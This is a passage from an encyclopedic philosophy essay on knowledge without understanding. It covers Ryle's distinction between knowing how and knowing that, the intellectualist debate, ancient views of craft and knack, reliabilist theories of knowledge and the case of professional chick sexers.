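# Knowledge without understanding: reliable know-how and conscious comprehension in people and machines

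## What "knowing" and "understanding" can mean

Knowledge without understanding means reliably getting something right without grasping why it works. Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether this counts as knowledge. Psychologists have looked for it in experiments, and the spread of capable computers has raised the same question about machines.

A standard example is a skilled cyclist whose sincere claims about how to balance and turn are all false. The philosopher Ephraim Glick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, pairs her with a self-taught skier who cannot give a beginner any useful instruction. The cyclist can clearly ride, but it is less clear whether her skill is a kind of knowledge and, if so, whether it consists of facts she holds but cannot state. She might gain something by learning the physics of the bicycle, even if her riding did not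 improve. What, if anything, passes through her mind as she leans into a bend is a further question, about consciousness, and the answer need not affect how well she rides. The same questions would arise if a machine rode the bicycle, and the answers might differ.

### Three kinds of knowledge

English speakers use the verb "know" for several relations. Knowledge-that, also called propositional knowledge, is knowledge of a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. Knowledge-how, or know-how, is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim. Acquaintance is knowledge of a person or thing one has encountered, such as John Smith.

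The division of knowledge into three kinds is more recent than it looks. The classicist Myles Burnyeat (in *Episteme*) traces it to two separate contrasts. Bertrand Russell distinguished acquaintance from knowledge-that, and Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in a lecture of 1945–46, which he developed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). From the 1950s on, textbooks combined the two contrasts and opened with the resulting three kinds. Ryle thought know-how was something other than a stock of known facts, and philosophers still dispute this.

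The grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to which kind of knowledge it describes. "He knows how to find her" usually means that he knows where she is, which is a fact. "I know that that is how to ride a bicycle", said while pointing at a rider, has the form of knowledge-that, but it is unclear what the speaker is claiming. Burnyeat points out that ancient Greek has three verbs for knowing, and none of them is used for only one of the three kinds. Glick describes a man who has been told to jog three times a week to get in shape. In a sense he now knows how to get in shape, but he has nothing like the swimmer's know-how. Psychologists make a related distinction between procedural knowledge, which shows in the performance of a skill, and declarative knowledge, which a person can recall and state.

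### Belief, truth and luck

On the traditional definition of knowledge-that, a person knows that something is the case if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified, meaning roughly that she has good grounds for it. The first condition rules out knowing falsehoods, and the third rules out lucky guesses.

Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a belief can meet all three conditions and still not be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), drawing on Duncan Pritchard, discusses this kind of luck and provides the material for the following example. Faulty wiring burns down a house. Someone who doesn't know the cause wants to deceive the owner and makes up a story that the wiring was to blame. The owner has every reason to trust this person and believes the story. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but it is true by accident, and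 most philosophers would deny that she knows the wiring caused the fire.

Pritchard separates this from what he calls environmental luck. Suppose the owner hears the truth from an honest and well-informed source, but every other source she could have asked would have told her a plausible falsehood. She was lucky to pick that source, though nothing went wrong once she had. Pritchard holds that she again lacks knowledge, but that she may well understand why the house burned. Reliabilism, a family of theories, addresses accidents by tying knowledge to how regularly the process behind a belief yields truths.

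None of these conditions requires the knower to explain anything. A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, with no idea why it rains or when it will stop. The definition also fits the cyclist badly, because her stated beliefs about balance are false. If she knows something about balancing, that knowledge is not in those beliefs.

### Three senses of understanding

In one sense, to understand something is to grasp why it is so. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled connects the spill with the knee that jostled the table. Understanding in this sense involves grasping how things are related, whereas someone can know that the coffee spilled without connecting the spill to anything else.

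"Understanding" can also mean being able to apply what one has learned to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Many philosophers would explain the first sense in terms of this one, since it is hard to say that someone grasps a cause if she can't tell what would happen without it. But someone can seem to have the first kind of understanding without the second. A student who repeats a correct explanation on her teacher's authority may be unable to do anything further with it.

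There is also the feeling of having understood. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted it because bad explanations can produce it as well as good ones, and conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil's work on illusions of understanding supports the claim that it is not sufficient. People often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedaling drives a bicycle forward, but turn out to be quite wrong.

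Hempel's target was a feeling of satisfaction, which is only part of what people mean when they call understanding subjective. Someone who follows a proof is conscious of its steps and sees how they fit together, though she may feel no satisfaction. We can call this state subjective comprehension. It is different from the feeling, so an argument that the feeling misleads is not an argument against it. People who doubt that a computer understands anything are often thinking of subjective comprehension, while those who say it understands tend to point to what it can do.

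A functional definition identifies a state by its causes and effects, regardless of how it feels or what it is made of. Clocks, for example, may run on springs or quartz crystals, but they are all clocks because they keep time. Ryle's account of know-how is similar in some respects. He wrote that people show they know how to tie a clove hitch by tying one, and also by imagining the knot correctly, teaching it, criticizing a clumsy attempt and working back from a bad knot to the slip that caused it. He took this knowledge to be a disposition to do these things when the occasion requires.

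A definition of this type allows that a machine could have the same state as a person. It fits the mechanic's kind of understanding well. It leaves out subjective comprehension, unless consciousness is itself a matter of function, as some philosophers of mind hold. It may or may not cover grasping why something is so, depending on whether "grasping" means an ability or a conscious act.

### Craft and knack

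The contrast is far older than this vocabulary. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that cookery is an art. A doctor has studied the patient's nature and the cause of the treatment and can explain both, while a cook relies on routine and on memory of what usually results. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates calls cookery "a habitude or knack" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, on Perseus) and says a practice is not an art if its practitioners cannot explain the cause of what they do. The Greek word for art or craft here is *techne*, and the word for a knack is *empeiria*, or experience.

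Socrates also objects that the cook aims at pleasure while the doctor aims at the good of the body, so a cook who could explain every dish would still not satisfy him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* summarizes a cleaner case from Plato's *Laws*. A slave doctor treats by experience and cannot explain his procedure, while the doctor of free men explains the treatment to his patients and so wins their cooperation. The slave doctor laughs at him for trying to turn his patients into doctors.

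Aristotle also uses a medical example in the *Metaphysics*. The man of experience knows that a remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates and many others. The man with the craft judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as the bilious, when they burn with fever. Aristotle grants that in practice experience seems no worse than craft, and that men of experience do better than those who have only theory, because the doctor has to cure Callias, who is an individual, and the theorist may not know how the general rule applies to him. He still ranks the craftsman higher because the craftsman knows the cause, and he treats the ability to teach as the test of such knowledge. The self-taught skier would fail that test. Aristotle compares manual workers to lifeless things, which act without knowing what they do, "as fire burns", except that the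 workers act from habit. The comparison assumes that habit carries no grasp of causes, which may not be true of a good carpenter.

Aristotle's word for knowledge in its strict form is *episteme*. His definition in the *Posterior Analytics*, as translated in *Theoretical Nous in the Posterior Analytics*, is that we think we have *episteme* of a thing when we think we know its explanation, know that it is the explanation, and know that the thing could not be otherwise. Burnyeat concluded that *episteme* in this sense should be translated as "understanding". According to Lesher (2001), *On Aristotelian Ἐπιστήμη as 'Understanding'*, Burnyeat reasoned that *episteme* centrally involves having explanations or being able to give them, which English speakers call understanding, whereas modern philosophers take knowledge to be justified true belief, which needs no explanation.

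The proposal won wide acceptance, but it doesn't fit every use of *episteme*. Lesher shows that Aristotle also uses the word for a whole discipline, such as arithmetic, and for first principles that have no further explanation. Aristotle uses the related verb for knowing a single truth about triangles. Lesher prefers "expert knowledge" or "disciplinary mastery", and notes that in Homer the verb nearly always means being skilled at something, such as throwing the javelin. Mendelsohn, in a doctoral dissertation, favors keeping "knowledge", partly because Aristotle allows that someone can have *episteme* of a fact without knowing the reason for it. *Episteme, demonstration, and explanation* (Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues, 2013) lists "science" as another common translation. The Greek terms also overlap, since Aristotle calls medicine both a *techne* and an *episteme*.

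Some of the disagreement about knowledge without understanding is therefore about what the words mean. Aristotle says that men of experience know that a thing is so but not why. A modern philosopher who says the cyclist knows how to ride need not be contradicting him.

### Four combinations

Reliable performance and comprehension often go together, as in the mechanic. The cyclist performs reliably but cannot explain how, and the same is true of the chicken-sexer, who can tell whether a chick is male or female but cannot say what the judgment is based on. Comprehension can also occur without performance, as in Glick's example of an aspiring golfer who has absorbed the books and videos but never held a club. A pianist who has lost her arms cannot perform either, but most people would say that she still knows how to play.

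A beginner with neither skill nor theory may still succeed once. David Carr imagines a novice trampolinist who performs a difficult somersault on his first attempt by chance. In one sense he was able to do it, but Carr denies that he knew how. Russian can mark a similar difference with forms of the verb for knowing how to do something. Burnyeat explains that one form applies to a swimmer who cannot swim at present because he has broken his leg, while another can describe a prisoner who managed to escape, without implying that he could do it again.

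Where a person or machine falls among the four depends on the range of conditions over which the performance is reliable and on what "understanding" means, so one has to state both. Ryle distinguished a pupil who gives the answers to multiplication problems by rote from one who works them out. Both give the same answers to problems the first pupil has memorized, and the difference appears only when the teacher sets a new one. The meaning of "understanding" matters for the cyclist, who has no correct account of balancing but copes with gravel and side winds she has not met before. Someone who defines understanding as the ability to handle new cases might credit her with a modest amount of it.

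Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. Conceptual argument can show that a definition includes a case it should exclude, as Gettier's did, but not how many actual people or machines resemble that case. A formal definition makes a claim exact enough to check, though critics may deny that it captures what people mean by knowledge. A thought experiment can hold performance fixed while removing comprehension, which is hard to do in real life, but it yields a judgement about an imagined case, and people's judgements differ.

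Experiments on people can reveal dissociations, in which a person has one capacity but lacks another that usually goes with it. Skill without any ability to report its basis would be one, although a person who cannot report it may lack only the words. Tests of machines measure reliability and, if the tasks are new, the mechanic's kind of understanding. If a machine may have encountered the tasks before, researchers face the teacher's problem with the two pupils, which is how to tell stored answers from worked-out ones. They can then change one of the machine's internal states and see whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. This helps to separate the two kinds of answer, but it does not directly show whether the machine has anything consciously in mind.

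According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is survey evidence that ordinary people agree with Carr that lucky performers such as the trampolinist have the ability but lack the know-how. Studies of whether people think someone can come to understand something by luck have given mixed results.

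## Whether knowing how is separate from knowing facts

Carr's trampolinist, who lands his somersault by chance, lacks something that a trained gymnast has, and philosophers disagree about whether it is information. Intellectualists hold that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, so the gymnast knows some fact about how to do the somersault. Anti-intellectualists deny this and usually identify know-how with an ability or a set of dispositions. If the intellectualists are right, the cyclist who misdescribes her own balancing must still know some truth about it, and a machine with know-how must also know such truths.

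For about half a century, most philosophers followed Ryle in rejecting intellectualism. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, and the question has been open since.

### The clever player and the dull pupil

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, opposed the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because some act of thinking accompanies and steers it. He asked what truths a clever chess player knows that his stupid opponent doesn't. The opponent could memorize every rule and tactical maxim the clever player can think to teach him and still play badly.

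An intellectualist could answer that the opponent has only learned the words, and would play well if he seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of it at that moment. If it occurs to him by luck, he may not see that it fits the position or how to act on it. Another truth about when to use the maxim would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle also rejected the suggestion that skilled players know the maxims "implicitly", arguing that someone could have all of that implicit knowledge and still be a fool in practice.

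Ryle adapted another case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher then tells him that if the premises and this new statement are all true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too, but however many such statements he accepts, he never draws the inference. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to move from some facts to others, and that no extra fact can supply this ability.

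The pupil is harder for the intellectualist to explain than the chess player. Chess is complicated enough that a bad player might lack some truth nobody has put into words, but the pupil already has the relevant truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Stanley replies that the pupil does not really understand the premises, because anyone who grasps the word "if" is disposed to draw such conclusions. This reply relies on a controversial theory of meaning. It also supports part of Ryle's view, since it makes a readiness to infer part of grasping a fact.

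### The regress

Ryle's most famous argument starts from the observation that people can think stupidly as well as act stupidly. If every intelligent act got its intelligence from an earlier intelligent act of thinking, no one could ever begin. He compared this to a world in which nobody has any money, so that nobody can borrow any. Philosophers reconstruct the argument in several ways. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has roughly these premises:

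1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
2. Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself something she does.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. By premise 2, she uses her knowledge of how to make one. By premise 1, this is knowledge of a fact, and by premise 3, she has to contemplate that fact. Contemplating is another thing she does, so she must also use her knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a second fact, which she must contemplate in turn. The series has no end, so she could never make the omelette. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and anti-intellectualists reject premise 1.

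Carl Ginet rejected premise 3 in a 1975 passage that *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small, 2017) quotes in full. His example is someone who leaves a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. She is using her knowledge that this will open the door, but she need not put that fact into words or bring it to mind. Ginet thought Ryle had shown only that people can exercise know-how without stopping to consider any proposition, and he pointed out that they can act on known facts in the same way.

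Stanley and Williamson object to premise 2 as stated, accepting it only for intentional actions. Ryle's own example of tumbling supports this restriction. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. But a driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate the fact that the light is red. If her contemplating is unintentional, the restricted premise does not apply to it, and the regress stops after one step. Alva Noë has suggested that such contemplation might be intentional but unconscious, though there seems to be little reason to think this happens every time a person uses what she knows.

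Ryle's defenders can restate the argument without any contemplation, by putting a different premise in place of 3 and 4:

5. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must also use her knowledge of how to use that fact, which is a separate piece of knowledge.

The cook who relies on a fact about omelettes now has to know how to use it. By premise 1, this know-how is knowledge of a second fact, which she must also know how to use, and so on. Ginet's door example does not block this version of the regress, because a person could open a door without thinking and still be using know-how to apply what she knows.

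The restriction to intentional action still has some force. The natural reason for accepting premise 5 is that using a fact is a further action, which requires know-how. If people respond to what they know more or less by reflex, they take no further action and need no further know-how. Intellectualists add that premise 5 implies that knowledge of facts is inert until someone selects and uses it, which they see no reason to believe. Stanley also argues that if using a fact took extra know-how, using know-how would too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

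Small thinks these replies miss Ryle's question, which was what makes an action intelligent. A person usually knows many ways to open a door. She can turn the knob with either hand, kick the door near the lock, or tell an admirer that she would like it open. Her choice may be clever or silly. Even if she sensibly decides to turn the knob, she may twist it so hard that it comes off. The fact that turning the knob and pushing opens the door explains neither why she chose well nor why she carried out her choice well. On Stanley's account, automatic mechanisms apply her knowledge. Small replies that such a process merely happens inside her, as when her pupils widen in dim light, so she gets no credit for acting intelligently.

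This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge of facts fully explains skilled action. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because know-how might be knowledge of a fact even if something else, such as practice or fine motor control, explains how smoothly a person acts on it. The regress argument does refute the idea that people must consult a truth before every intelligent act, but few intellectualists now hold that idea. Cath (2019) reports in *Knowing How* that philosophers still disagree about whether any version of the argument defeats intellectualism itself.

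### Thinking of a fact practically

The modern case for intellectualism begins with language. To know where to find an Italian newspaper is to know a fact that answers the question "Where can I find one?" Linguists treat knowing who, what and when in the same way, and Stanley and Williamson extend the treatment to knowing how. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that you could swim that way yourself. One way is enough, so a person with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

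Other languages complicate this argument. The French for "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", which has no word for "how". In Russian, a speaker can use two different verbs to say that John knows how to play the piano but does not know how to do it. Intellectualists reply that the first part of the Russian sentence can be about how people in general play, while the second is about John himself. Even if they are right, how people report a mental state is only one source of evidence about it, and several critics want to give more weight to psychology.

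The theory also faces a counterexample much like Ryle's chess player. A beginner watches someone swim while her instructor points and tells her, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She believes the instructor, so she now knows that this is a way she could swim, but she still does not know how to swim.

Stanley later proposed that "could" has two readings here. The beginner knows how she could swim after training, but to know how to swim, she must know how she could swim in her present physical state. Glick, who devised the cyclist and golfer examples, answers with Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body has not changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She then knows the fact Stanley's proposal requires, but she would still drown.

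Stanley and Williamson had already offered a different answer, based on modes of presentation, or ways of thinking about a thing. In a well-known example, John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, who is Perry himself. He knows that someone is making a mess, but he will not check his own cart until he thinks of that person as himself. Stanley and Williamson suggest that there are also practical modes of presentation. The beginner at the pool and a good swimmer may know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but only the good swimmer thinks of it practically, which brings dispositions to act.

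Many philosophers found this obscure, and John Koethe argued that it presupposes know-how. Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* reconstructs his reasoning. Stanley and Williamson seem to accept that anyone who knows how to do something, and faces no obstacle, can do it. Suppose Hannah knows, under a practical mode of presentation, that a certain way of cycling is a way for her to ride, but does not know how to cycle that way. She might then be unable to ride even when she faces no obstacle, although the theory implies that she knows how to ride. To rule this out, the practical mode has to include knowing how to cycle that way, so the analysis explains knowing how to ride partly by knowing how to do something else.

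An intellectualist could accept Koethe's conclusion and still say that know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, even if this kind can't be defined without mentioning know-how. Assassination, for example, is a kind of killing even if nobody can define it in terms of killing alone. Glick thinks this concedes too much, because it leaves open the possibility that knowledge of a fact merely accompanies know-how. Intellectualists could also deny that a person who knows how to do something is able to do it when there is no obstacle. That would block Koethe's argument but make it less clear what the practical mode of presentation contributes.

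Glick thinks the smuggling charge largely fails and raises a different objection. We can naturally say that Perry would stop and check his cart if only he thought of the messy shopper as himself, but not that Hannah would be able to ride if only she thought about her instructor's cycling a little differently. Glick also questions which state explains the other. A person swinging a hammer can think "this is how to do it" in a way that an onlooker cannot. But she may be able to think this because she already knows how to use the hammer, in which case her know-how cannot consist in that thought.

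Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify practical modes of presentation by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest steps that a given system can execute and specifies how to combine them. A drawing robot, for example, might have only two basic operations, moving forward ten centimeters and turning right ninety degrees. It cannot directly execute "Draw a square," but it can execute "Move forward, turn right, and repeat until you have done this four times," which describes the same task, provided it can also count repetitions. On Pavese's model, someone thinks practically of a way of swimming when she represents it through instructions she can carry out.

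This partly answers Koethe's charge, because the analysis ends in basic operations that the system can perform without needing to know how to perform them in any further sense. But on this account, anyone who represents a task practically can perform it, so Pavese is closer to Ryle than those intellectualists who deny that know-how requires ability. The comparison explains how a stored procedure can be practical, but not what makes it knowledge, since the robot could run its procedure without knowing that this is a way to draw a square.

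### Why ability is not enough

An example from Katherine Hawley suggests that know-how requires more than reliable ability. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she absent-mindedly taps on her cigarette pack, and the tapping annoys him. She succeeds every time she tries, so she has a reliable ability to annoy Joe, but most philosophers who discuss the case deny that she knows how to.

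The usual explanation is that Susie does not annoy him intentionally, because what she does on purpose is not what bothers him. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute accept that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Many also accept a stronger principle, that a person knows how to do something if and only if she is able to do it intentionally. The trampolinist fails this test because he succeeded by fluke, and Susie fails it even though she succeeds consistently.

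The stronger principle has its own counterexamples, most of which concern people who seem to keep their know-how after losing the ability. Two examples are the pianist who has lost her arms and a cook who still knows how to make Christmas pudding although an explosion has destroyed all the sugar in the world. Defenders reply that both could still succeed in normal circumstances, with arms or with sugar. Cath describes a more difficult case, due to John Bengson and Marc Moffett, in which a mathematician knows the procedure for finding any digit of pi but could not reach a sufficiently distant digit even in normal circumstances. These cases threaten the claim that know-how requires ability, but they do not help with Susie's case, where the problem is the reverse.

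Intellectualists can use Susie's case to support their own view. She seems to lack knowledge of a fact, that the tapping annoys Joe. If someone told her, she could start annoying him that way on purpose. On many theories of action, doing something intentionally means following a plan that includes a belief about the means. A belief that is true by luck does not seem to be enough. Someone who happens to cut the right wire does not intentionally defuse the bomb, apparently because she did not know it was the right wire. If intentional action always requires knowledge of the means, then it always involves both know-how and knowledge of a fact, and intellectualism offers a simple explanation of why they go together.

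Kieran Setiya has challenged the role of belief. Someone recovering from a paralyzing injury may not believe that he can clench his fist, yet still intend to clench it and succeed. A Rylean can also hold that know-how is just the ability to act intentionally, with no knowledge of facts involved, but must then explain how intentions guide action without such knowledge. The argument from action is probably the intellectualists' strongest, because it does not depend on English grammar and it explains what is wrong in Susie's case.

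Under this requirement, reliable performance is not enough for a machine to have know-how. Bengson and Moffett, whom Small quotes, note that even "simple machines and plants" can have bare abilities and dispositions. A thermostat keeps a room warm more dependably than most people would, but few would say that it does so intentionally. Even if a more complicated machine did well on every test of performance, one would still need to know whether it had anything like a goal and a plan, and whether the plan picked out the means that actually work. Suppose a robot follows a plan to keep pigeons off a roof by flashing a light, but the whirr of its motor is what scares them. The robot clears the roof every time, but its plan, like Susie's, is wrong about what works, and fitting a quieter motor would expose the mistake.

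Ryle distinguished intelligent skill from habit. A circus seal can learn complicated tricks by drill, which produces habits that need no intelligence. A recruit who learns to shoot and read maps also learns to recognize and correct mistakes, so he can improve on his instructions. Pavese, in *The Epistemology of Skills*, similarly treats the ability to adjust an action as it unfolds as a mark of skill. Observers can look for this ability in a machine without first deciding whether it intends anything, but they would have to check that its designers had not drilled the corrections into it one by one.

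### Belief as a disposition to act

Intellectualism seems to imply that people have beliefs they would deny having. The cyclist's stated beliefs about balance are false, and some ball players misdescribe how they follow the ball with their eyes. Robert Stalnaker answers by defining belief by what people do. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

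Suppose Athena catches ball after ball, always intentionally and by the same method. She is disposed to do what the method requires, and if the method works, doing so gets her what she wants. She therefore believes that this is a way for her to catch the ball, whatever she says when asked, though she may also hold a false theory about it. Similarly, the cyclist's riding could show a true belief about balancing even if she also holds a false one that she expresses in conversation.

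Susie taps her cigarette pack whenever she wants to annoy Joe, as would someone who believed that tapping annoyed him. To avoid crediting her with this belief, the definition has to count a disposition as covering what she would do in other situations, as well as what she has actually done. If her pack were empty, she would presumably buy more cigarettes, whereas someone who knew that tapping annoyed Joe would just tap the pack.

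Ryle took know-how to be a set of dispositions, and Stalnaker says something similar about knowledge of facts. If Stalnaker is right, much of the disagreement between the two sides disappears. Intellectualism about know-how becomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a form of anti-intellectualism about belief and knowledge in general. Ryle partly anticipated this view. He imagined someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out how far it is to a village in between. We would say that this person no longer knows the distance, or has it stored where he cannot get at it.

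In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney discusses her puppy, who has learned to sit on command. She is willing to say both that he knows how to sit when told and that he knows he should sit, and she thinks the two remarks describe the same accomplishment. In her view, neither phrase names a state inside the dog. She also argues that practical modes of presentation bring back Ryle's regress, since one can always ask whether a person is thinking of the fact under the correct mode.

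Knowing how would again look somewhat separate from knowing facts if people had to be able to state what they know, but this requirement is difficult to defend. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can explain his technique against left-handers only by acting it out and saying "This is the way I fight against a southpaw". He still seems to know that this is how he does it. People often express factual knowledge by pointing, as when someone picks up a wrench and says that this is the tool for the job. Explaining a performance is a further skill, which a good performer may lack.

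Some differences between knowing how and knowing facts remain even if belief is a disposition. A person who knows that Turin is in northern Italy can usually pass this on by saying so, but nobody learns to swim just by being told how. Intellectualists reply that some knowledge of facts is also hard to pass on in words. For example, an eyewitness to a murder knows what happened in a way that the jury cannot acquire from her testimony.

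Luck may also affect know-how and knowledge of facts differently. Suppose Charlie wants to change a light bulb and knows almost nothing about light fixtures. He consults a manual that its disgruntled author has filled with misleading instructions, but the page on light bulbs happens to be accurate, and he follows it perfectly. This is environmental luck, like that of the homeowner with one honest source. Many would deny that Charlie knows the instructions are correct, but some philosophers judge that he does know how to change the bulb. J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard argue that know-how can survive this kind of luck, although knowledge of facts cannot. If so, know-how is in this respect more like understanding as Pritchard conceives of it.

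Stanley replies that ordinary speakers tolerate luck in reports of factual knowledge too. Suppose a teacher gives each child a slip of paper naming a city, and only one slip says "Vienna". It seems true to say that one of the children knows what the capital of Austria is, even though that child has the right answer by luck.

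## Knowledge defined by reliability

The child who draws the slip marked "Vienna" has the right answer by luck. The problem could be that she has no good reason to trust her slip, or that drawing a slip is a bad way to learn about capitals because nearly all the slips are wrong. If the slips are the problem, the teacher could fix it by printing the right answer on every one. The child might then come to know the capital of Austria without gaining any new reason for her answer.

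Externalism is the view that a knower need not have access to what makes her belief knowledge. Its best-known form, reliabilism, holds that a belief's standing depends on how reliably beliefs formed in the same way turn out true. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification, though he grants that it has well-known problems.

### Four definitions

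The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in a short note, published posthumously in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. Certainty here means that the believer is fully confident. Elsewhere in the volume, Ramsey describes a belief about a particular matter as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", and a traveler can steer by a good map without knowing how it was drawn.

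Ramsey's definition drops the traditional demand for good grounds. He was unhappy with the word "process" because a sound method of inference can start from a false premise. He therefore suggested that the belief must ultimately be caused by things other than beliefs, in a way one can more or less rely on to give true beliefs, and that any beliefs along the way must be true. The last condition excludes many of the cases Gettier made famous three decades later. For example, the homeowner who believes a liar's accidentally true story about the wiring probably relies on the false belief that the liar knows what happened.

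In *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, Tang (2025) reconstructs Ramsey's argument for caring about reliability. Ramsey was willing to say that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning only that it avoids such caterpillars after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. In general, beliefs guide action, and a belief helps its owner get what she wants by being true. A single belief can therefore be good or bad only by being true or false. But beliefs come from mental habits, and we can judge a habit by how often it leads to truth. For Ramsey, calling a belief reasonable means praising the habit that produced it. Tang stresses that Ramsey requires only that the habit be reliable, not that the believer know it is.

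This is a good argument for wanting reliable habits, but it is less clearly an account of what "knowledge" means. Tang thinks Ramsey was open to revising ordinary concepts.

In 1973, David Armstrong compared a knower to a good thermometer. A lucky true belief is like a broken thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which is right whenever the room happens to be at 20 degrees. A good thermometer is built so that, in suitable conditions, it reads 20 only if the temperature is 20. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong held that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is knowledge if it has properties that are "nomically sufficient" for its truth, meaning that the laws of nature guarantee that a belief with those properties is true. Unlike Ramsey, Armstrong did not require certainty or a reliable process, because he thought a belief could be knowledge however it arose, as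 long as it indicated the truth. But his standard of reliability was stricter, since Ramsey required only a way of forming beliefs that one can "more or less" rely on.

Alvin Goldman's paper of 1979, "What Is Justified Belief?", went back to processes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman wanted to define justification without using words such as "reasonable", which already contain the idea. Suppose Arthur justifiedly believes two things that together entail a third. He also believes the third, but only because he hopes it is true. He has excellent grounds available, yet his belief is unjustified because the grounds did nothing to produce it. Wishful thinking often produces false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce true ones. Goldman proposed two principles:

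1. If a reliable process produces a belief, the belief is justified.
2. If a belief results from reasoning that is conditionally reliable, and the beliefs the reasoning started from are justified, the new belief is justified too.

Reasoning is conditionally reliable if it usually yields truths when it starts from truths. Goldman left the required proportion of truths vague. It can fall short of 100 percent but has to be well above half.

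Goldman drops Armstrong's guarantee, so a justified belief can be false. His principles define justification, so a definition of knowledge still has to add truth and some protection against luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1986 account of knowledge combined two kinds of reliability. A process is globally reliable if it works well across its many uses, and locally reliable if it would also work in situations close to the actual one. The homeowner who happens to ask the one honest source among plausible liars uses a method that is globally but not locally reliable.

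Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) left justification out of the definition altogether. He began with signals, such as the position of a needle on a gauge. Let *r* be a signal and *k* what its receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A person then knows that *s* is *F* when the information that *s* is *F* causes or sustains her belief that *s* is *F*. Dretske illustrated the role of *k* with a peanut hidden under one of four shells. Two people see that the third shell is empty. One of them has already found the first two empty, so seeing the third gives her, but not her companion, the information that the peanut is under the fourth.

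Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 because with anything less, information would be lost as people passed it on. Suppose 0.95 were enough, and a message goes through ten people, each with an independent 0.95 chance of repeating it faithfully. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6, yet each person would have counted as informed by the one before. However, hardly any signal meets the strict standard if every remote possibility counts, since any gauge might break. Dretske replied that only relevant possibilities count. That is plausible, but it makes the definition less exact than the formula appears, because someone has to decide which possibilities are relevant.

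### Knowers who cannot give grounds

A dog knows that its owner is at the door, and a two-year-old knows that there is milk in the cup, though neither can assess evidence. Adults often know facts, such as that Turin is in Italy, without remembering how they learned them. Reliabilism can count all of these as knowledge, because perception and memory can be reliable whether or not the knower can defend them.

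The argument is weakened by the fact that a person can have grounds without being able to state them. The child sees the milk, so someone who ties knowledge to grounds can say that her visual experience is her ground. A better example would be an adult who is reliable but has no idea what she is going by, and many philosophers thought the chicken-sexer was one. In a version Robert Brandom has passed on, sexers believe they tell male chicks from female by sight but actually do it by smell.

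Real chick sexers are less mysterious. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals and watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over fifty years. The sexer opens the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. The five professionals estimated their best accuracy at 99.4 percent on average, at about 960 birds an hour. They had careful records to base these estimates on, because hatcheries paid them for each correctly sexed bird. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each success and charged 35 cents for each mistake.

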